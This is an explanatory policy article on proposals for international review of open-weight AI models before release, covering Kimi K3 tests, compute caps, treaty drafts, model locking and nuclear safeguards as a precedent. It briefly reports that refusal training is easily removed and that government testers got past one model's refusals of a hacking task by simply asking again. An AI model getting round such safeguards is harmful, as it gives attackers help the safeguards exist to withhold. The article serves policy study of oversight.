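# International review of open-weight AI models before release

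## Open model weights and the limits of a compute cap

International review before release is a proposed rule that would require developers to send a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model to an international organisation before publishing it for anyone to download. The organisation would test the model and decide whether the developer could publish it. No such review exists, though draft treaties contain parts of one, and the British and American governments already test some models themselves. The case for review starts from what developers publish and the fact that nobody can take it back afterwards. It also depends on a weakness in a better-known proposal to limit the computing power used in training.

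### Weights, open release and fine-tuning

An AI model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a four-bit storage format, so the whole model takes up about 1.4 terabytes and fits on one consumer hard drive.

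A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. A company with an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service from the first day and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It has since published them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, under a licence that permits modification and redistribution but requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. "Open-source" ought to mean more than "open-weight". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) keeps the two terms apart because many "open" releases leave out the training data or code, which outsiders would need to rebuild a model rather than just alter it.

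The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-VL-A3B, a smaller Moonshot model that handles images and text, in turn on mathematics, medical material and remote-sensing images. The medical stage changed only 301 of the model's "experts", the sub-networks among which it divides its work. The finished model scored 51.4% on medical questions, compared with 50.6% with full retraining, and the whole training sequence ran about one and a half times as fast. Fine-tuning produces a derivative model, which can be made without the original developer's knowledge.

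### What publication makes permanent

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. Özcan and colleagues likewise write that there is "no undo button". People can copy the weights, share them and run them on private machines that no one monitors.

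Running a model also takes far less hardware than making one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. An ordinary laptop cannot run the largest models, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerator chips for K3. But this obstacle does not last long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its collection *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best performance of a year or less before.

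Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also an unreliable safeguard once its weights are published, because anyone who holds the weights can train it to comply. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again, without retraining the model. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken a model's protections by accident while fine-tuning it for another purpose.

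A decision about a model can bind everybody only before its weights are published. A reviewer who holds a model back can change that decision a month later, but cannot undo a release. Before clearing a model, the reviewer therefore has to assume that some users will run it without its refusals.

### What open release is good for

Open release has benefits as well as risks, which is a reason to review models rather than ban their release. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and can adapt the model to its own work. No supplier can change or discontinue the copy it uses. Researchers can also study the weights directly, which some safety research requires.

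Open-weight models can also cost less to run. AISI paid roughly $85 for one long run of a simulated cyberattack with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5. It estimated that the same run would cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open weights also mean that users don't have to rely on the developer's computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new K3 subscriptions three days after launch because demand had exceeded its capacity. Once the weights are out, other companies can host the model.

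The economic value of all this is harder to judge. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run, but they offer it as a parallel, since few studies measure open-weight models themselves.

People disagree about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems, and its chief executive argues that such models can fend off millions of attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, who replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which sells closed models, expects attackers to have the greatest advantage in biology, where a defence against a new virus takes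 years. But in a July 2026 statement, Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", opposed a ban, and asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Under this approach, the treatment of an open-weight model would depend on whether it has dangerous capabilities.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed like closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released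 between January and September 2025. AISI thinks its figures slightly understate the open models' capabilities, because it did not try especially hard to get the best performance from them.

Other measurements differ, partly because they test other things. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across general abilities in the first part of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in April. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public scores make open models look better than they are. The most recent figure, from October 2026, is for hacking, where Epoch AI placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this figure does not show that the gap is widening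 again.

Until July, American companies and policymakers had relied on estimates that the United States led China in AI by six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then cast doubt on those estimates by beating the leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a ranking of front-end coding. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says the model still trails both overall. One estimate, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, put China's lag at three to five months.

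The gap stayed wider in hacking. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks; the strongest models did so in about 20. But in one of ten attempts K3 completed the entire network attack, which the agencies estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has been given initial access, though the simulation had no active defenders.

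The agencies published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Their tests had found a worrying capability, but the agencies had no authority over what Moonshot, a Chinese company, did next.

### Why a cap on training does not settle the matter

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data by the number of weights used for each token, and then by six. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on 16 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's launch announcement gives no training-compute figure, so this is only an illustration. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

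A compute cap is a treaty limit on the total computation used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for instance, contains a draft agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The idea has practical appeal because large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few factories make and inspectors can count. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and a cap would end that growth.

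A compute cap would not stop capabilities from advancing, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^25 / 3^*t* after *t* years. That reaches 10^24 when 3^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. A capability that requires ten times the cap today could therefore be reached legally in just over two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same calculation in chips, where a job that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

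Threefold a year is a widely used but shaky estimate of algorithmic progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Scher and Barnett also work, suggests a still higher rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time for 10^25 FLOP to become 10^24 |
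|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 3 years 4 months |
| 3× | Common estimate | 2 years 1 month |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 7 months |
| 60× | MIRI | Just under 7 months |

These rates may overstate how fast the decline would be under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more in larger training runs. If that is right, developers who could no longer scale up would lose part of the gain, and the decline would slow. But the finding extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, and Epoch AI points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Even the slowest rate in the table would use up a tenfold margin in a little over three years, which is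 a short time for a treaty.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can further reduce the compute needed to build a capable model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Unless a treaty restricted distillation, developers under a compute cap could still use it to learn from larger models that predated the cap.

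Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their compute limit to become more capable, "potentially much more". Their draft therefore lets the parties change the thresholds and restricts research into better algorithms, which could slow the rise in capability. But a lower cap applies only to later training runs, not to weights that a developer has already published.

A treaty that permits any open release therefore needs a way to check how much compute a developer used and a way to judge what the finished model can do. Inspectors can calculate compute from chips, electricity use and training records. Judging what the model can do requires access to it, people who know how to attack a network or culture a virus, and a decision about how much danger is too much.

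Judging models by training compute can produce quite different results from judging them by capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a figure it marks as speculative, and scores the model at 150 on its general capability index. Its figures for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, are 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 148 points. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error. An inspector enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped GPT-5 and passed Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download.

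## Proposals for international review before release

Proposals published since March 2025 contain parts of a binding international review of candidate models, which are finished models whose weights a developer wants to publish. Most of these proposals would control training rather than publication, so the chance to stop a developer usually comes before the model exists.

### Approval before training

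The most detailed text is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The draft sets up an Executive Council, which decides policy and the budget, and a Coalition Technical Body, which checks whether members comply, tracks chips, reviews models and proposes changes to the thresholds. The council's only members at first are the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

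The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose 15-member council would decide most matters by majority vote. Unlike under the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone. A training run would also count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, a rule the MIRI draft leaves out.

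The MIRI draft exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP. For a run between that threshold and the cap, the member state with jurisdiction over the developer must report the plan in advance and give the technical body supervised access to the code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the model, including the final one, and can order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities.

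This is a strict check on training, but a run cannot be paused after it ends, and no article requires the developer to get permission before publishing the weights. The draft bans deployment only for superintelligence, and its limits on publishing apply to prohibited research. An inspector might ask for a promise not to publish as a condition of approving a run, but the only conditions the draft mentions are changes to the run.

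Article XIII lets the technical body require tests of any model that a developer has declared and trained within the limits. The tests are meant to show whether the treaty's thresholds need changing, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives the same purpose. Suppose they show that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can carry out serious cyberattacks. The head of the technical body could immediately lower the cap for thirty days, and the council could then extend the change. Other developers could no longer train such a model, but the developer that already had one could still publish it.

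Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit models by capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training. That is a good reason to use compute when approving a training run, but not to disregard tests of a finished model when deciding whether to release it. Omitting those tests makes more sense given the cap, which they set below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. Kimi K2.5, whose estimated training compute was nearly six times the cap, would have been illegal to train. If the cap keeps every new model harmless, review before release adds little. It would matter if better algorithms made models under the cap dangerous, which Article XIII is meant to detect.

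The draft's notes also cover weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open, and accept that nobody can prevent people from using them. The draft instead limits modification by banning further training of an existing model if that training uses more than 10^23 FLOP, and requiring approval if it uses between 10^22 and 10^23.

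These limits would still allow a lot of fine-tuning. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb a training run reaches 10^22 FLOP after 10^22 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11), or about 16 billion tokens. Fine-tuning K3 on ten million tokens would use less than a thousandth of that and need no approval. The draft's chip rules would restrict some of this work. Anyone whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory in total, the amount in 16 Nvidia H100s, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so nobody could hold the whole model on unmonitored chips, but many smaller models would fit easily.

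### Control over finished models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would instead make the decision depend on test results. The treaty would rely on a network of safety institutes, which are government testing bodies such as AISI. The institutes would set a compute threshold, and developers of models above it would have to let public-sector testers examine the models at intervals during development. The testers would see at least part of a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

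Under the proposal, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. If they determine that it does, the member states must ensure that development pauses. The proposal does not specify what happens when an institute is not convinced that a model is safe but has not shown that it is dangerous. This would be the usual case for open release, because tests can miss abilities that users later bring out.

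The treaty's provisions do not mention open weights either. A pause would stop a developer that was still training a model, but one that had finished could publish the weights, arguing that it had nothing left to develop. Scholefield and colleagues surveyed earlier proposals and found several, including one from the campaign group PauseAI, in which test results determine whether a developer may deploy a model. A ban on deployment could cover publishing the weights if the treaty defined deployment to include it.

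Member states would be responsible for enforcement and might also do much of the testing. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run their most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdictions, so they would have to accept one another's results. American and Chinese institutes, for example, would each clear their own country's models, and other members would need a reason to trust results they could not reproduce.

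A technical lock would make a refusal harder to ignore. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes "model locking", in which a secure processor would control what goes in and out of each AI chip and, during training, encrypt any model weights that leave it. Researchers could still train and test the model on those chips, but to run it elsewhere they would need a decryption key from an oversight body, which could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. A more advanced version could require several parties to agree to unlock the model.

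Locking comes closest of these ideas to controlling release, because encrypted weights are useless to anyone who downloads them. But it needs new secure hardware, which Al Ramiah and colleagues expect to take one to five years of research, and governments would have to require that hardware for large training runs. Even then, the developer could misuse the model internally.

The lock would work only once for an open release. An open-weight model has to run on anyone's machine, so approval would mean handing over weights that no longer need a key. After that, the oversight body could not restrict copies or derivative models. Al Ramiah and colleagues also leave open what standard a model must meet to be unlocked. They reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for halting training, because such tests miss unknown kinds of failure. The same objection applies to any test that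 decides whether to unlock a model.

### Hosting sites, shared standards and a global forum

In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, suggests that governments could also act through the sites that distribute models. A neutral standards body would set requirements on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test models against them. The United States could then require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

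MacCarthy's case is largely about trade. Without security guarantees, MacCarthy argues, the United States and China will end up banning each other's best models. That would be expensive for American companies, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A worldwide boycott of Chinese models would also be hard to organise, because other governments have seen the United States use export controls to cut off access to American models.

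A hosting rule needs no treaty, so one government could adopt it fairly soon. But it would restrict access to a model rather than its publication. A Chinese developer could publish the weights at home without a certificate, and American users could download them from a site outside US jurisdiction. National restrictions on hosting sites already have limited effect. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in The Wire China (June 2026) that China bans Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

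A certificate may also imply more assurance than testing can provide. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by AISI that evaluations cannot yet provide confident assurance that a system is safe. A hosting site could check that a model had passed the required tests, but a pass would be limited evidence that the model was safe.

Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and Casper, a computer scientist, propose starting with a US-China working group of technical and policy experts, who would meet regularly to compare concerns and practices. If that went well, the group could develop shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and later agree on capabilities that no model should have. None of this would need a treaty at first.

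They think open models are an unusually good subject for two rivals, because anyone can download the weights and check whether a model meets a standard. Checking a closed model requires trust or special facilities. Both governments also want open models to thrive, and a serious incident could turn the public against them in both countries. But outsiders can inspect the weights only after publication, when it is too late to withdraw them, so a review before release would still need private access to the model. Openness would let each country check what the other had already approved, which might discourage careless approvals.

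OpenAI has suggested a more ambitious body but given fewer details. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed a global organisation led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum that would set standards and analyse capabilities and risks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman modelled it partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees civilian nuclear energy. Two weeks later, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) described American state and federal rules as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

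Altman's forum would make AI technology available to the countries and companies that take part and follow its rules. That is a useful incentive when a developer controls access to its model, but a weak one for open weights, which anyone can download whether or not their government has joined.

The two treaty proposals have the most legal force, but neither clearly applies it to publication.

| Proposal | Binding or voluntary | Who tests | Power after a bad result | Are open weights named? |
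|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Binding treaty | Coalition Technical Body | Pause training; change thresholds | In notes and preparatory steps, with no release rule |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Binding treaty | Safety institutes or other public bodies | Member states pause development | Not in its provisions |
| Model locking (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Binding hardware requirement | Oversight body or evaluators | Withhold the key | Yes, as unauthorised public release |
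| OpenAI's forum (SiliconANGLE) | Unclear | Independent experts would analyse risks | Possibly loss of access to technology | Unclear |
| Certification (MacCarthy) | Binding on US hosting sites | Authorised auditors | Sites may not host the model | Yes |
| Shared standards (Loke and Casper, in The Wire China) | Voluntary at first | No designated tester; anyone can inspect published weights | None at first | Yes, as the main subject |

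### The argument over mandatory testing

On 24 July 2026, a day after the British and American agencies published their tests of Kimi K3, a group of technology companies released an open letter defending open weights. Fortune (2026) reported that the group, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, urged policymakers to promote open-weight models to keep the United States ahead. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend although they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

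Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) starts with the history of open-source software. Developers who could study and change one another's code built much of what the internet, large companies and the US military now rely on. The comparison with open-weight models holds well for innovation but less well for safety. When open-source software has a flaw, the maintainers can publish a fix, and most users have good reason to install it. But if a model can help with an attack, an attacker will keep the old copy even after a safer version is released.

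Willison also quotes the letter's argument that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", since outsiders can breach or misuse them too. That is true, and it is a reason to test closed models as well, but it doesn't justify exempting open ones.

Amodei took this position in Anthropic's July statement, a reply to the letter. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He disputes their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thinks tests before release should settle such questions. The tests would apply to the most capable models from any country and exempt weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

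Amodei says that the testing "would need to be global" and include China. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-designed biological weapons. He does not say in the reply who would test a Chinese model or what would happen to one that failed.

The rest of Amodei's programme could make Chinese agreement harder to get. He also wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on large-scale distillation of American models. Loke and Casper point out that Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they soften the effect of American chip controls. Beijing would therefore have to accept limits on models that help it cope with restrictions Washington intends to keep. A release review also wouldn't address Amodei's greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance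 or repression, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army.

MIRI's researchers object to relying on a release gate because it comes too late. "We need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained," write Scher and colleagues, because after that governments must control how people use the model as well as how they train new ones. Reviewing releases does not protect against theft of the weights or misuse by the developer, but it does cover the one step that makes the weights available to everyone, and it could operate alongside a training cap.

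According to Scholefield and colleagues, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect near-term progress to come from declarations and non-binding agreements rather than binding treaties. They cite geopolitical rivalry, differences between American, Chinese and European policy, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify treaties. Scholefield and colleagues still favour a treaty, but accept that governments may act only after AI has caused visible harm.

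### What the United States and China have agreed

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both sides showed interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to further talks between their governments, according to Loke and Casper. American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups was one of three AI topics scheduled for the summit, though neither government confirmed this. MacCarthy hoped the talks would begin in July by sharing information about risks and testing methods, with no agreement expected at that stage. In August, however, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) described a growing split between the two countries in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

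Loke and Casper report no commitment by the United States or China to test open-weight models before release, accept the other's results or delay publication. Even the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest go further than current commitments. They want the United States to work with China now on standards for open weights and for testing models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Later, the two countries would notify each other before major training runs and deployments.

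### What no proposal yet supplies

None of these proposals sets a standard that a model must meet before publication. MacCarthy's standards body would have to write one, as would whoever held the key to a locked model. The treaty proposals rely mainly on training compute to decide which models need attention, and Amodei refers to "sufficiently capable" models without defining them. A developer could not tell from any of these texts whether it had to submit a finished model, or how dangerous the model would have to be for the reviewer to refuse it.

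A full system of review before release would also need rules for derivative models. The MIRI draft limits the computing power used to modify a model, but a small change can matter more than a large one if it removes the model's refusals. No proposal specifies whether approval of one model covers later versions, or whether a company that merges two approved models must submit the merged model for review.

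The proposals also lack a procedure for deciding on releases. The 30-day rule in the book's draft treaty applies to training runs, so it sets no deadline for a decision on release. Under the MIRI draft, only member states can start a dispute, so a company whose model the reviewer blocked would have to persuade its government to take up the case. None of the texts offers compensation for a mistaken refusal or specifies who would pay for damage caused by an approved model.

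None of these schemes could stop developers in countries that had not joined from publishing their models' weights. MacCarthy's hosting rule could keep an uncertified model off American sites. The MIRI draft allows sanctions, and force as a last resort, against countries that try to build superintelligence, but it has no procedure for an ordinary model whose weights someone outside the treaty has published.

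## Nuclear safeguards as a precedent

Several proposals for governing AI, including the forum Sam Altman suggested, borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency runs nuclear safeguards, which combine declarations, accounting and inspection. Governments have let its foreign inspectors into sensitive plants for decades. But the inspectors check what states do with nuclear material, which is a different job from deciding whether a developer may publish a model.

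### How the inspections work

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept inspections under a standard agreement. The IAEA set out its terms in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). The agreement covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities once the material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Its only purpose is to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear explosives.

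The process starts with the state, which must run its own accounting system and send the IAEA an initial report of all the nuclear material it holds. The state also describes each plant, including its location, capacity and how material moves through it. The agency uses this description to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones where it can measure everything that enters and leaves.

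The state then reports changes within 30 days of the end of each month, and the plant's operator periodically measures what is there. Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. The books should show 110. If the operator finds 109.5, the missing half kilogram is "material unaccounted for". The cause could be theft or measurement error, so the agency gives the figure with its margin of error.

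Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements, and can use seals and surveillance equipment. They usually give a day's or a week's notice, though they can make some routine visits unannounced. For reactors, the agreement limits routine visits to an average of 50 inspector-days each per year. If the information is inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection, but it needs the state's consent to enter additional places.

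The agency reports its conclusions to the state and, once a year, to its members. If it cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material, the matter goes to the 35-country Board of Governors. The board can call for urgent action and report the state to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors originally concentrated on material that states had declared. That changed in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in some countries that already had standard agreements. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information, though states have to accept it separately.

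### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

To plan inspections, the IAEA needs to know how much missing material would be dangerous. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) also estimates conversion times, which are how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. The 2001 edition gave matching timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion.

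| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
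| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For highly enriched uranium, the 25 kilograms refers only to the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% in June 2025. That contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), which is between ten and eleven significant quantities.

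These figures are open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Adopting that figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, so its members argue about the cost as well as the physics. The one-month goal is also longer than the 7 to 10 days a state might need to convert plutonium metal.

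Inspectors also do not expect to catch every diversion. Under the 2001 glossary, they chose how many items to measure by aiming for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where they wanted high confidence and a 20% chance where they accepted low confidence. They usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less.

### Early notice and the dispute with Iran

Each country agrees practical details with the IAEA in "subsidiary arrangements". One clause, Code 3.1, sets the deadline for giving the IAEA a description of a new plant. The original version normally required this at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material, when the state might already have built most of it. The modified version requires it as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first. This early notice is the closest nuclear parallel to telling a treaty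 body about a model before it is finished.

Iran accepted the modified version in 2003, but told the IAEA in March 2007 that it was returning to the 180-day rule. The IAEA's legal adviser (2009) held that neither side could change the arrangements alone. In September 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* quotes an IAEA report in which Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007. The United States claimed that construction had started before Iran dropped the modified version. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) argued that Iran was in breach either way, because it had needed the agency's consent to drop it.

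Iran later resumed applying the modified rule, then stopped again in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes Iran as the only country that has a standard agreement and significant nuclear activities but does not apply the rule. The agency has therefore received no early design information for the new reactors Iran has announced.

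Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency in February that the attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Even before the bombing, Iran had complained that the agency expected more of it than its obligations required (*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

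For AI, the equivalent duty would be to report a decision to train a model. The MIRI draft would already require members to report planned training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which would give testers time to prepare. But outsiders struggle to establish when someone made a decision. They could not agree on when Iran decided to build Fordow, and a developer can start a training run in an existing data centre, without a new building that satellites might photograph.

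Inspectors can also learn more from a plant's design than testers can from a training plan. The design shows how much material the plant can process, while a training plan shows how much compute the developer will use but not what the model will be able to do. Early notice would help a treaty body schedule its tests, but the body would still have to test the finished model.

### Verification is different from licensing

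The IAEA does not license nuclear plants or products. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors must avoid delaying the construction, start-up or operation of a plant. A state must notify the agency before it exports more than a small amount of nuclear material. Inspectors may measure and seal the shipment, but they may not delay exports or the unpacking of imports. A body that reviews AI models before release would need the power to delay, which was deliberately withheld from IAEA inspectors.

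A nuclear inspector checks whether a state's account of its material is true, while a reviewer of a candidate model has to decide whether the model is safe enough to publish. A developer can be completely honest about a dangerous model, so the reviewer needs a standard of acceptable risk as well as accurate information.

Mistakes also have different consequences. When nuclear accounts produce a false alarm, inspectors investigate while the plant keeps running, but a false alarm in a release review can block a model that would have been safe to publish. A review body that wanted to block few safe models might accept weaker evidence of safety, and so approve more models that are dangerous.

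A false clearance, the approval of a dangerous model, is even harder to correct. If nuclear inspectors miss a diversion, they may find the gap at the next inventory, perhaps before the state has built a weapon, but they cannot count on that. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that by November the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The uranium still exists in particular places, though, and inspectors could measure it if Iran let them in.

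Once open weights are released, there is almost no time to correct a mistake. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would take about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. The IAEA's tightest timeliness goal for detection is one month, and a reviewer who took that long to discover an error would be far too late.

### Counting uranium and copying weights

Nuclear accounting works because removing material from a store leaves less there to count. Copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector could find the weights on the server where the developer had declared them and still not know whether another copy existed. Logs and network monitoring might reveal copying that an inventory would miss.

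AI also has no agreed equivalent of a dangerous quantity of plutonium. Experts may disagree over whether that threshold should be 4 or 8 kilograms, but they all measure plutonium by mass. A model's danger depends on what it can do, which tools its users have and how far they can improve it by fine-tuning. Training compute can be measured, but the comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 suggests that it is a poor guide to capability.

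Model weights are easier to check than uranium in one respect, because computers can compare files without measurement error. A treaty body could compare cryptographic hashes to confirm that a developer had published the same weights the body tested. These hashes are short codes calculated from the files, and they would almost certainly differ if anyone had changed a single weight.

Inspectors can count AI chips, so chips resemble nuclear material more closely than model weights do. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a better precedent for a compute cap than for a review of finished models, though the two could share inspectors and declarations.

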